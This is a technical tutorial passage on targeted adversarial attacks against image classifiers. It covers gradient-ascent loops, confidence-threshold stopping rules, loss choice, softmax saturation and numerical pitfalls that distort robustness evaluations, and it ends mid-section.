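# Targeted adversarial examples by normalised gradient ascent to a confidence threshold: the method and its weaknesses

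## What the attack does, line by line, and where it comes from

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand object categories of the ImageNet dataset. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is usually so small that a person would still give the original label. Security researchers make adversarial examples to find out how an attacker might get past a spam filter or a malware detector. Others use them to measure how fragile a model is, because a model that scores well on ordinary test images may still change its answer after a tiny edit.

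One of the simplest ways to make a targeted adversarial example is to pick a wrong class, repeatedly nudge the image in the direction that most raises the model's probability for that class, and stop when the probability is high enough. The method fits in two lines of pseudocode, and most of its weaknesses come from choices made in those lines.

### Terms

The last layer of a neural-network classifier gives each class t a raw score z_t, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. Researchers usually call the softmax probability the model's confidence, though a model with a confidence of 0.95 isn't necessarily right 95% of the time.

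Arithmetic with a probability p is easier on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of the target class, called the log-odds margin below, equal its logit z_t minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits.

Unlike training, an attack keeps the network's weights fixed and calculates how the output would respond to a change in the pixels. The input gradient of p_t lists these sensitivities, one for each pixel value, and points in the direction in which a very small change raises p_t fastest. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes this gradient in one backward pass.

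In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance, called the target class, t, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) gave a practical reason for choosing a target in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. ImageNet has so many similar categories that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another.

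The recipe above is a white-box attack, because computing exact gradients requires full access to the model's structure and parameters. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has this access, and black-box if the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

Two distances are commonly used to measure the size of a change to an image. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. For example, in a 28 by 28 greyscale image of a digit, with pixel values between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.05 gives an L∞ distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, so it is the smaller edit by L2 but the larger by L∞.

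### The loop

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the procedure in a form close to this. (They write ε for the step size. Since most of the literature keeps ε for a limit on distance, the step size here is α.)

```
x_adv ← x
while p_t(x_adv) < 0.95:
    x_adv ← clip(x_adv + α · g/‖g‖₂, 0, 1)     with g = gradient of p_t at x_adv
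```

The first line copies the original image, which the model classifies correctly. The attack adds no random starting noise, so the same image, model and target should give the same result every time.

The `while` line runs the model on the current image and continues the loop as long as the target-class probability is below the confidence threshold. Tanay and colleagues chose 0.95 to match the median confidence on their test images, after a one-off rescaling of the softmax.

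The last line recomputes the gradient at the current image, because in a deep network the best direction changes as the image moves. It divides the gradient by its L2 length, so that the size of the step does not depend on how steep the probability is at that point, and adds α times the resulting unit vector to the image. Finally, it clips the result, setting any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, to keep pixels within the valid range.

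Nothing in these lines pulls the altered image back towards the original. The change is small only because the image starts at x and the loop stops early. After k steps the image is at most kα from x, but it is closer if the path bends or clipping shortens a step, so the final L2 distance has to be measured separately rather than inferred from the step count.

As printed, the loop runs until p_t is no longer below 0.95, which may never happen. Kurakin and colleagues warned that none of the attacks they tested guaranteed a misclassification, and the same holds here. The image may get close to a local maximum of p_t that is lower than 0.95 and then step back and forth across it, since every step has the same length. Clipping may also cancel each step once the pixels that matter have reached 0 or 1. If the gradient is exactly zero, dividing by its length produces "not a number" (NaN), most programming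 languages evaluate NaN < 0.95 as false, and the loop ends as though the attack had worked.

Practical code therefore needs a cap on the number of steps and a flag that records whether the threshold was really met:

```
x_adv ← x;  steps ← 0
while p_t(x_adv) < c and steps < max_steps:
    g ← gradient of p_t at x_adv
    if ‖g‖₂ = 0: break
    x_adv ← clip(x_adv + α · g/‖g‖₂, 0, 1)
    steps ← steps + 1
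success ← ( p_t(x_adv) ≥ c )
return x_adv, ‖x_adv − x‖₂, steps, success
```

In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) ran a closely related attack with explicit settings. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 80 images, with a target confidence of 0.99, a step size of 0.004 (about one grey level out of 255) and a cap of 1,000 steps. Their steps used only the sign of each gradient entry, whereas Tanay and colleagues used the L2-normalised gradient. They chose values that would make the attack succeed on every image without tuning for each one, which is sensible for a study of what attacked images look like to people. Success on every image isn't guaranteed when evaluating a model's robustness, so the results must list any image on which the attack ran out of steps as a failure, because its final distance is not the distance to the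 threshold.

### One run by hand

The loop can be worked through by hand on a linear model with two classes. Let the log-odds margin of the target be w·x + b, where the weight vector w has L2 length 4. The gradient of p_t is then p_t(1−p_t)w. Its length changes with p_t, but normalising it always gives w/4. Each step of size α = 0.25 therefore adds 0.25 · w/4 to the image, which raises w·x, and so the log-odds margin, by 0.25 × 16/4 = 1.

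Suppose that the target starts with a probability of 0.05, which gives a margin of ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, and that no pixel ever reaches 0 or 1.

| Step | L2 distance from x | Log-odds margin | Target probability | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.94 | 0.05 | original |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.94 | 0.125 | original |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.94 | 0.28 | original |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.51 | target |
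| 4 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.74 | target |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 0.89 | target |
| 6 | 1.50 | 3.06 | 0.955 | target |

The label flips at step 3, at a distance of 0.75, and the confidence reaches the threshold at step 6, at a distance of 1.5. Both distances are slightly too large because the loop checks only after whole steps. The exact crossings are at 2.94/4 = 0.736 and 5.89/4 = 1.472. A smaller α would bring the measured distances closer to these values but require more gradient computations.

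Half of the distance in this run comes after the model's answer has changed, because the run starts at a probability of 0.05, which is as far from 0.5 in log-odds as the 0.95 threshold is. Two people could run the same attack on the same image and report a distance of 0.75 if they measure when the answer changes, or 1.5 if they measure at the threshold.

An L2 change of 1.5 moves each pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 1.5/28 = 0.054, or about 14 grey levels out of 255, if all the model's weights have the same magnitude. Each weight is then 4/28 = 0.143. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. If every one of n pixels moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, and the average weight has magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. With 784 pixels, the rise is 0.054 × 0.143 × 784, which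 matches the 6 units of log-odds in the table. Because the rise grows with n, an image with more pixels needs a smaller change in each one.

A linear model is also the best case for the attack. The straight line along w is the shortest path to any given confidence, so the attack finds the minimum distance plus the overshoot of its last step. In a deep network the path can bend, so the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would have worked.

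### Where the loop comes from

The closest precursor is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, before most of the work on deep networks. It attacked support vector machines and small neural networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files. The algorithm scales the gradient to a unit vector, takes a step of fixed size, moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region if it has gone beyond a maximum distance, and stops once a step brings almost no progress. The stopping test as printed has the wrong sign, so any successful step would end the loop. An optional term pulls the sample towards known harmless files, because plain descent can reach regions with no training data, where the classifier's output means little.

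Biggio and colleagues also argued that an attacker should seek a confident misclassification, because if a sample only just crosses the decision boundary, a defender can defeat it by shifting the decision threshold a little. Their attacker therefore aims for as much confidence as the distance limit allows.

In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make deep image classifiers fail. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits them with the first demonstration. They looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the optimiser minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss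 for the target class, and an outer search tries different weights. The 2018 loop keeps the target class and the 0-to-1 limit on pixel values but drops the explicit penalty on size.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced L-BFGS, which was slow, with a single step called the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. On a linear model, this is the best step under a limit on L∞ distance, just as a step along the L2-normalised gradient is best under a limit on L2 distance. On a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, a step of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

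In the same year, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a stated confidence as a stopping point for a different purpose. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, they looked for images that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with near certainty. In one of their experiments, they followed the gradient of a softmax output until the network's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, so there was no original label to change and no distance to keep small. The loop of Tanay and colleagues is very nearly the same, except that it starts from a real photograph, normalises the gradient and uses a lower threshold.

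Kurakin and colleagues returned to taking repeated steps. Their basic iterative method applies the sign step many times and clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The targeted version increases the log-probability of the class the model rates as least likely. They fixed the number of steps in advance at the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a step size of one grey level, which was enough to reach the edge of the permitted region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) recognised this method as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation, and started it from random points in the permitted region.

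Universities still teach versions of the loop. A Georgia Tech assignment, borrowed from Stanford's CS231n course, asks for gradient ascent on the target's score until the model is fooled. The copy of the assignment in ztlevi's *Fooling images*, posted online, includes a hint to normalise the gradient before each step. Czech Technical University's *Lab 5* has students make a network classify a labrador as, for instance, a wall clock by raising the softmax output within a fixed L2 distance. The University of Texas at Arlington's *Gradient ascent* lecture slides apply the technique to ResNet50V2, a large pretrained network, with "goldfish" as the target.

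### Three stopping rules

These attacks differ more in when they stop than in how they update the input. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes every such attack as a trade-off between a more confident mistake and a smaller change, and sorts attacks by how they make that trade-off. Fixed-budget attacks set the size of the change and look for the worst mistake. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes any mistake. Attacks with a confidence threshold set the required confidence and don't limit the size of the change.

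**A distance limit** tests whether an attacker who may change the image by at most ε can make the model fail. Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem as finding the largest loss anywhere within the limit. In the hand-worked run, the target reaches only 0.28 with a limit of 0.5, so the attack fails; with a limit of 1.0 it reaches 0.74. The failure is conclusive for the linear model because no other change of length 0.5 could do better. For a deep network, how conclusive a failure is depends on how well the attack searched. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly. This is fair evidence that gradient methods seldom do much better, though the researchers allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

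Stopping at **a change of label** measures how far the image is from being classified as t. This is the Georgia Tech rule, and in the hand-worked run it gives 0.75. With many classes, the label can change to t while t's probability is well below 0.5, because t only needs a higher probability than each other class. The resulting image is just past the decision boundary, so a small disturbance can reverse the change.

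**A confidence level** can be used to measure how much the image must change before the model assigns t that much confidence. In this run, the change is 1.5. The extra distance past the boundary helps an attacker, as *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that examples one model misclassifies with higher confidence tend to be better at fooling other models, though they require larger changes. The number is harder to interpret as a measure of robustness, because it depends on both the distance to the boundary and how quickly the model's confidence rises beyond it. Two models with the same boundary can therefore get different scores.

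A run to 0.95 normally passes the label change first, so code that stores the distance, label and probability after every step can report the distance at both points without extra work. If the label changes at a distance of 0.75, the stored path also shows that an attack can succeed within a limit of 0.75. But if the label has not changed by 0.5, that shows only that this path failed, and an attack that spent all its steps searching within 0.5 might have succeeded.

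## Choosing what to increase: probability, log-probability or logit gap

The loop increases the target's probability, p_t, but it could instead increase any other quantity that rises as the image moves towards the target class. Many published attacks use the logarithm of the probability or a difference between logits. Because the loop rescales every gradient to length one, only the gradient's direction matters in exact arithmetic. In practice, its size also matters if the numbers become too small for a computer to calculate that direction.

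### The gradients

Write ∇ for an input gradient, so that ∇z_t lists how the target's logit responds to each pixel. The softmax formula gives ln p_t = z_t − ln Σ_j exp(z_j). The gradient of the last term is an average of all the logit gradients, in which each class counts in proportion to its probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the whole expression simplifies to a sum over the other classes, the target's rivals:

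```
∇ ln p_t  =  ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j  =  Σ_{j≠t} p_j (∇z_t − ∇z_j)
```

Each difference ∇z_t − ∇z_j is the direction that most quickly raises the target's logit relative to class j. The differences for more probable rival classes get more weight.

By the chain rule, ∇p_t = p_t ∇ ln p_t. The factor p_t is a positive number, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and normalising removes it. In exact arithmetic, the loop therefore takes the same steps whether it increases the probability or its logarithm. The log-odds margin, m = ln(p_t/(1−p_t)), gives the same steps again:

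```
∇p_t      =  p_t (1−p_t) ∇m
∇ ln p_t  =  (1−p_t) ∇m
∇m        =  Σ_{j≠t} r_j (∇z_t − ∇z_j),     where r_j = p_j/(1−p_t)
```

The shares r_j add up to 1, so ∇m is a weighted average, with no factor in front that shrinks as p_t approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.94 for husky, 0.05 for wolf and 0.01 for the target, tabby cat. Husky has 0.94/0.99 = 0.95 of the non-target probability, so the first steps mainly raise the cat's logit relative to the husky's. If the probabilities later reach 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, husky and wolf have equal shares, and each step raises the cat's logit relative to both.

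The logit gap is the target's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is positive exactly when the model predicts the target. Its gradient is ∇z_t − ∇z_r, where r is the other class with the largest logit. At the start of the husky example, this gradient points in almost the same direction as ∇m. When wolf's logit overtakes husky's, r changes from husky to wolf, and the gradient changes abruptly.

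Switching between classes can waste steps. Suppose that husky and wolf have equal logits in a linear model, and that their difference vectors are equally long and 120 degrees apart. A step against husky raises the target's logit by one unit relative to husky's but lowers it by half a unit relative to wolf's. An attack on the logit gap alternates between the two classes, so it gains half a unit on both for every two steps. An attack on the probability moves midway between the two directions and gains half a unit on both with every step. Both attacks end up in about the same place, but the attack on the logit gap takes twice as many steps.

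In deep networks, the alternation can make an attack fail as well as slow it down. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one run towards class 7, classes 8 and 9 alternated as the most probable, and the attack never succeeded. Against one model, 226 of 512 images had at least one distance limit at which the prediction switched to the same class ten times or more, and against another model, 265 did.

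The simplest alternative, used in the Georgia Tech assignment, is the target's logit alone, which leaves out the rivals. A step that raises the cat's logit by 2 and the husky's by 3 counts as progress, although it makes the cat less probable. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner described the opposite mistake in an older attack, which chose pixels by adding up their effects on all the logits with equal weight. If a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 but that of the least likely class by 15, the attack would not change the pixel, even though the least likely class had almost no chance of winning. Weighting the rivals by probability avoids both errors.

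### Saturation at the start and at the end

The factor p_t(1−p_t) in front of ∇m is 0.25 when p_t is 0.5 and approaches zero as p_t approaches 0 or 1. A softmax output is saturated when its probability is so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient nearly vanishes. If the target's probability is one in a million, the factor is also about one in a million. At the usual stopping point of 0.95 it is still 0.0475, so saturation is a problem for this attack at the start, when p_t can be close to 0.

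The gradient of the log-probability has only the factor 1−p_t, which is close to 1 when the target is unlikely. It is therefore large at the start of a targeted attack and fades only after the target has become the most likely class.

An untargeted attack with the same loss behaves the opposite way. It lowers ln p_y, where y is the correct class, so the factor is 1−p_y. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999999, the gradient starts at a millionth of the size of ∇m. Most papers call the negative log-probability of a label its cross-entropy loss, and many of their warnings about vanishing cross-entropy gradients come from untargeted attacks. Those warnings don't necessarily apply to an attack that raises the log-probability of a chosen wrong class.

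In 2017 Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on 1,000 examples from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The results below are for random targets with clipping after each step, the set-up closest to the loop.

| Quantity in the objective | Success rate | Mean L2 distance of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability, up to 0.5 | 71% | 7.60 |
| Gap between probabilities | 74% | 15.06 |
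| Log-probability | 100% | 4.11 |
| Logit gap | 100% | 3.41 |

Their attack minimised the distance plus a constant times the objective, so the objective's gradient had to stay in balance with the distance term throughout the run. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so no single constant suits both. For the target probability, the constant had to be about a million on average.

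By the formulas above, only the probability has a tiny gradient at the start of a targeted attack. Carlini and Wagner blamed this effect for the log-probability's results too, and called cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives. Their own figures support neither claim, since the log-probability never failed in their experiment and its distances were about 20% longer than those of the logit gap.

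The probability would also work better as an objective in the loop than the experiment suggests. A normalised step has no distance term to balance, so a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ works as well as one of 2⁻¹, until the gradient becomes too small for the number format to represent.

### Where computer arithmetic gives out

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating point (fp32) or in bf16, a 16-bit format with a similar range but far fewer significant digits. Scientific code often uses 64-bit floating point (fp64). All three formats represent numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. In fp32, a positive number can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1.

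*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes how rounding affects standard softmax code. The code first subtracts the largest logit from every logit to prevent overflow. If class t has the largest logit, the softmax denominator becomes 1 + e⁻ᵐ, where m is the log-odds margin. Once m passes about 5.5 in bf16, 16.6 in fp32 or 36.7 in fp64, the denominator rounds to 1. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and the gradient for that class's logit is exactly 0. The gradients for the other logits stay nonzero until the exponential underflows, at a margin near 88. For example, with logits of 9, −9 and −9, the margin of the first class is 17.3, so in fp32 standard libraries return zero for both its loss and the gradient for its logit.

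These rounding limits apply when the probability of the class is close to 1. A targeted attack starts far from them, at a negative margin, and with a threshold of 0.95 it stops at a margin of 2.94, below even the bf16 limit. A threshold of 0.999 corresponds to a margin of 6.9, beyond that limit.

An untargeted attack on a confident model can start past the limit. The gradient then lacks the entry that would lower the correct class's logit and keeps only the entries that raise the rivals' logits. Normalising scales the remaining gradient to full length, so the attack takes a full step in a direction that may also raise the correct logit.

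When a targeted attack differentiates p_t itself, the limits at 5.5, 16.6 and 36.7 do no harm at the start, because the code stores p_t as a number near 0, where precision is good, and rounding 1−p_t to 1 doesn't matter. The first hard limit is underflow, which in fp32 makes both p_t and its gradient 0 at a margin of roughly −88.

The loop fails well before that because it divides by the length of the gradient. Calculating the length means squaring every entry, which doubles the exponent, so the squares underflow at about half the margin at which the entries do. Barron and colleagues put the fp32 limit at entries smaller than 2⁻⁶³, and reached it at a margin of about 38 in their training runs. In the linear model from the hand-worked run, where every weight is 0.143, an attack reaches it at a margin of about −42.

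Suppose that this model starts at a margin of −60. Each gradient entry is about 10⁻²⁷, which fp32 can represent, but its square rounds to zero, so the gradient's computed length is also zero. Dividing the gradient by this length gives plus or minus infinity, which clipping turns into 1 or 0, so a single step makes every pixel fully white or fully black. If a gradient entry is itself zero, that pixel becomes "not a number" instead. The safer version of the loop records a failure, which makes the image look robust even though a correctly calculated step would have raised the margin by 1.

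Programmers often add a small constant, such as 10⁻⁸, to the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero. Barron and colleagues analysed the same technique in Adam, an optimiser for training networks. The normalised step keeps nearly its full length while the gradient is much larger than the constant, but shrinks in proportion to the gradient once the gradient is much smaller. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, this change happens at a margin of about ln(10⁸) = 18.4.

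In the attack, this causes a stall instead of a crash. At a margin of −30, the gradient of p_t in the linear model has length 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, so each step is about 0.00004 times its proper length. A thousand steps raise the margin by roughly 0.04. The run ends at its step cap with an almost unchanged image and no error message.

The remedy is to calculate the margin directly from the logits and differentiate that:

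```
others ← all logits except z_t
m ← z_t − logsumexp(others)
g ← gradient of m at x_adv
stop when m ≥ ln(c/(1−c))          (2.94 for c = 0.95)
```

Here logsumexp is the standard library function that computes the log of a sum of exponentials without overflow. In exact arithmetic this version takes the same steps as the original loop and stops at the same point. Its gradient doesn't vanish when the target probability is near 0 or 1, because the calculation leaves out the factors that shrink to zero there.

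A library's combined log-softmax function also works at the start of a targeted attack. For a very unlikely target, its gradient is 1 for the target's logit and nearly −1 for the leading rival's. Calling softmax and then taking the logarithm is unsafe because p_t may already have underflowed to zero. Switching to fp64 delays underflow until the margin reaches about −708, but it is slower and doesn't remove the cause.

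Some models have no single set of logits. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, built ensembles of networks whose softmax probabilities they averaged, so any member's softmax could saturate. To check whether saturation was making the ensembles look more robust than they were, they attacked the average of the members' logit gaps, and also built a version of the ensemble that averaged logits. Under their strongest attacks, the original four-network ensemble still classified 49.7% of the images correctly and the version that averaged logits 48.7%, so saturation had very little effect on the measured robustness. The loop can use the exact log-odds of the averaged probability, which equal the log of the sum of the members' p_t minus the log of the sum of their 1−p_t. Code can calculate both terms from each member's log-softmax.

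### How saturation has misled evaluations

The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed. It trains one network with all its logits divided by a high temperature, T, before the softmax, then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The second network has to produce larger logits to make up for the division, so its outputs saturate when it is run at T = 1. Carlini and Wagner found that when the networks were trained at T = 100, the absolute values of the second network's logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. Most wrong classes then had a probability that rounded to zero in fp32.

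Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the logits succeeded every time, though they needed somewhat larger changes to fool distilled networks. For random targets, the mean L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But across networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the distance had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05), whereas the older attacks had failed more often as the temperature rose.

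Dividing the logits by T again made the L-BFGS attack succeed, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the evaluation on 100 test images and reported robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a distance limit. The original attack left robust accuracy at 95%, and the same attack on the logits reduced it to 1%. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left it at 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with a loss based on logits. With the wrong loss, Auto-PGD therefore overestimated robustness more than the original attack did, despite its better optimiser.

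Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested how the scale of the logits affects an attack. They ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD on 1,000 images against a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted class. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. With smaller logits, the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

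Their results for the same model on the full test set show how large the error can be. The model scored 81.30% on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy was still 79.67% under Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy. Robust accuracy fell to 44.50% with an untargeted loss built from ratios of logits, and to 41.16% with a targeted version of that loss. Most of the drop from 79.67% to 41.16% therefore came from the choice of loss, and only about three points came from attacking specific targets.

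Some models are easier to attack when their logits are made larger rather than smaller. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training trains a model on attacked images to make it harder to fool, and the variant they studied gives more weight to training images that PGD can flip in few steps. When they multiplied the logits by 10 before running PGD, the model's robust accuracy fell from the published 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on a model with ordinary adversarial training, whose robust accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%.

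Hitaj and colleagues explained the drop as the return of gradients that the defence had suppressed. This does not fit the formulas well, because multiplying the logits of a correctly classified image by 10 makes its softmax more saturated. More likely, the change altered the gradient's direction, since temperature affects the rivals' shares as well as the gradient's length. In the husky example, husky's share is 0.95 at T = 1, but it falls to 0.57 when the logits are divided by 10 and rises to practically 1 when they are multiplied by 10. Large logits thus turn the probability attack into an attack on the logit gap, while small ones spread its gradient over all the rivals. On the reweighted model, the plain attack's gradient was probably spread too widely.

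Anyone who uses rescaling as a test should therefore try factors on both sides of 1 and keep the strongest result for each image. Hitaj and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 100. (Temperature also changes the confidence that the model reports, and with it the point at which the loop stops.)

### Losses built from logits

Three losses do not use the softmax. In the table, z_(k) is the k-th largest logit and y is the correct class.

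| Loss | Quantity that a targeted attack increases | Rivals that count |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap (Carlini and Wagner) | the smaller of κ and z_t − (largest other logit) | only the largest |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (Croce and Hein) | (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2) | mainly the correct class |
| Minimal difference (Lin and colleagues) | minus the sum, over all j ≠ t, of max(0, z_j + δ − z_t) | all those level with or above the target, equally |

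**The logit gap** has an adjustable ceiling, κ, which sets how far the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit. With κ = 0, the gradient becomes zero as soon as the label changes. An attack that must reach a confidence of 0.95 needs a higher κ or no ceiling.

**The difference-of-logits ratio** stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, so a defence cannot weaken it just by inflating them. Croce and Hein designed it because extreme rescaling could in principle also defeat the logit gap. Auto-PGD left 43 models built to resist L∞ attacks with an average robust accuracy of 54.00% using cross-entropy, 49.46% using the logit gap and 48.53% using the ratio. Some models showed much larger differences, including one that kept 89.48% under cross-entropy and 0% under the targeted ratio. Across all the versions of PGD they tried, the logit gap was up to 21 points worse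 than the ratio on a single model, and never more than 5 points better.

Most of this advantage should disappear in a loop with normalised steps. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the gradient of the logit gap ten times longer, but normalising removes that difference. Croce and Hein's measurements fit this, since they found only marginal differences between the losses when they used L2-normalised gradients for attacks with an L2 limit. But they tested only a handful of models under that limit, none with saturation as severe as in the 89.48% case.

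The ratio has two drawbacks for an attack that runs to a confidence threshold. Its numerator compares the target only with the correct class, so a third class may end up with the highest logit. That counts as a success if any wrong label will do, but not if the attacker needs class t. Raising the ratio also doesn't necessarily raise p_t, because p_t depends on the scale of the logits and the ratio does not.

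The ratio's denominator can also weaken the attack. Pintor and colleagues tested a model with an extra class for rejecting suspicious inputs. The model gave nearly equal scores to all classes when an image was unlike its training data, so the denominator became extremely small and the loss saturated. The model's robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 20% when the attack used the ratio and 2% when it used cross-entropy.

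**The minimal-difference loss** helps when pushing down one rival class lets another take its place. At each step, it pushes down every class whose logit is at least as high as the target's and ignores the rest. Lin and colleagues compared it with the other losses in targeted attacks on nine adversarially trained models, seven for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 16/255, Auto-PGD found on average 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial examples with this loss than with the best of the older ones. The loss has no gradient once the target leads, so it cannot then raise the target's probability to 0.95. The constant δ, which breaks ties, is 10⁻¹⁵, so fp32 code rounds it away when adding it to a logit of ordinary size.

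The same experiments support the log-probability as an objective for targeted attacks. The logit gap was the best of the three older losses on six of the seven CIFAR-10 models. On the seventh, out of 10,000 attempts, cross-entropy succeeded in 243 where the logit gap failed, and the logit gap succeeded in 76 where cross-entropy failed. Even the minimal-difference loss missed 124 examples that cross-entropy found on that model, though it found 234 that cross-entropy missed. Counting an image as broken if either of two losses succeeds therefore gives a lower and more accurate robustness figure than running the better loss alone.

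### High loss without a wrong answer

Maximising cross-entropy loss can also favour an image that fails to fool the model over one that succeeds. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of one image, both within an L∞ distance of 8/255. In the first, the model gave the correct class 30.25% and the strongest wrong class 20.24%, so it was still right, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, it gave the correct class 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, so it was wrong, but the loss was only 1.057.

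This can happen because an untargeted attack may lower the correct class's probability by spreading it over many other classes, none of which becomes the most probable. Liu and colleagues put the rate of such cases at 1.5% to 3%. On one adversarially trained network, PGD failed on 190 images for which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, yet the loss on PGD's versions was higher by 0.105 on average.

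A targeted attack concentrates the probability on one class. If p_t is above 0.5, no other class can be ahead, so a run that reaches 0.95 cannot end this way. Below 0.5, a milder form of the problem is possible. The model does not predict a target with probability 0.40 if another class has 0.45, but it does predict a target with 0.30 if no other class has more than 0.25. When a distance limit ends the run early, code should therefore keep any image along the path that the model assigned to the target, even if a later one has a higher p_t.

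Liu and colleagues' attack, sequential difference maximization, first lowers the correct class's probability. It then lowers the second-largest probability, the third-largest and so on, to help the leading wrong class. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, it fooled the model on 54.3% of images at the 8/255 limit, averaged over four kinds of adversarial training, compared with 49.3% for PGD and 50.1% for Auto-PGD. Carlini and Wagner's much older attack reached 52.5%, so it already achieved a large part of the gain over PGD. Liu and colleagues tested their losses on adversarially trained models. Because the losses are calculated from softmax probabilities, they would also saturate on a model with very large logits.

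### Which objective to use

The log-odds margin is the best default when the loop has a target class and a confidence threshold. It gives the same steps as the original method wherever the original works, and it still works where p_t underflows. Researchers can therefore switch to it and still compare their distances with published ones.

If the only aim is to find out whether the label can change to t within a distance limit, a second run with the logit gap or the minimal-difference loss is worth adding. The minimal-difference loss is the better choice if the logged predictions alternate between rival classes.

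If any wrong label counts as a success, untargeted cross-entropy should not be the only attack. Croce and Hein ran targeted attacks on the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, these attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version of the same loss in 35 of 36 comparisons. On a ten-class dataset, nine targets cover every wrong class but take nine times as much computation as a single run.

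Not all existing results obtained by differentiating p_t need repeating. Each image's starting margin, which takes one forward pass to calculate, shows whether its result is at risk. In fp32, underflow may have caused failures that started at a margin below about −40, or below about −18 if the code added 10⁻⁸ to the gradient's length.

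## Normalising the gradient and choosing the step size

Rescaling every gradient to length one keeps the loop moving where the gradient is tiny, but a fixed step length may be too long to stop in the right place or too short to reach it.

### The best step of a given length

If d is a small change to the image and g is the gradient of the objective, the objective rises by about g·d. The best step of length α is the d that makes this product largest, and it depends on which distance the attacker uses:

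```
L2:   d = α · g/‖g‖₂      rise = α‖g‖₂
L∞:   d = α · sign(g)      rise = α‖g‖₁
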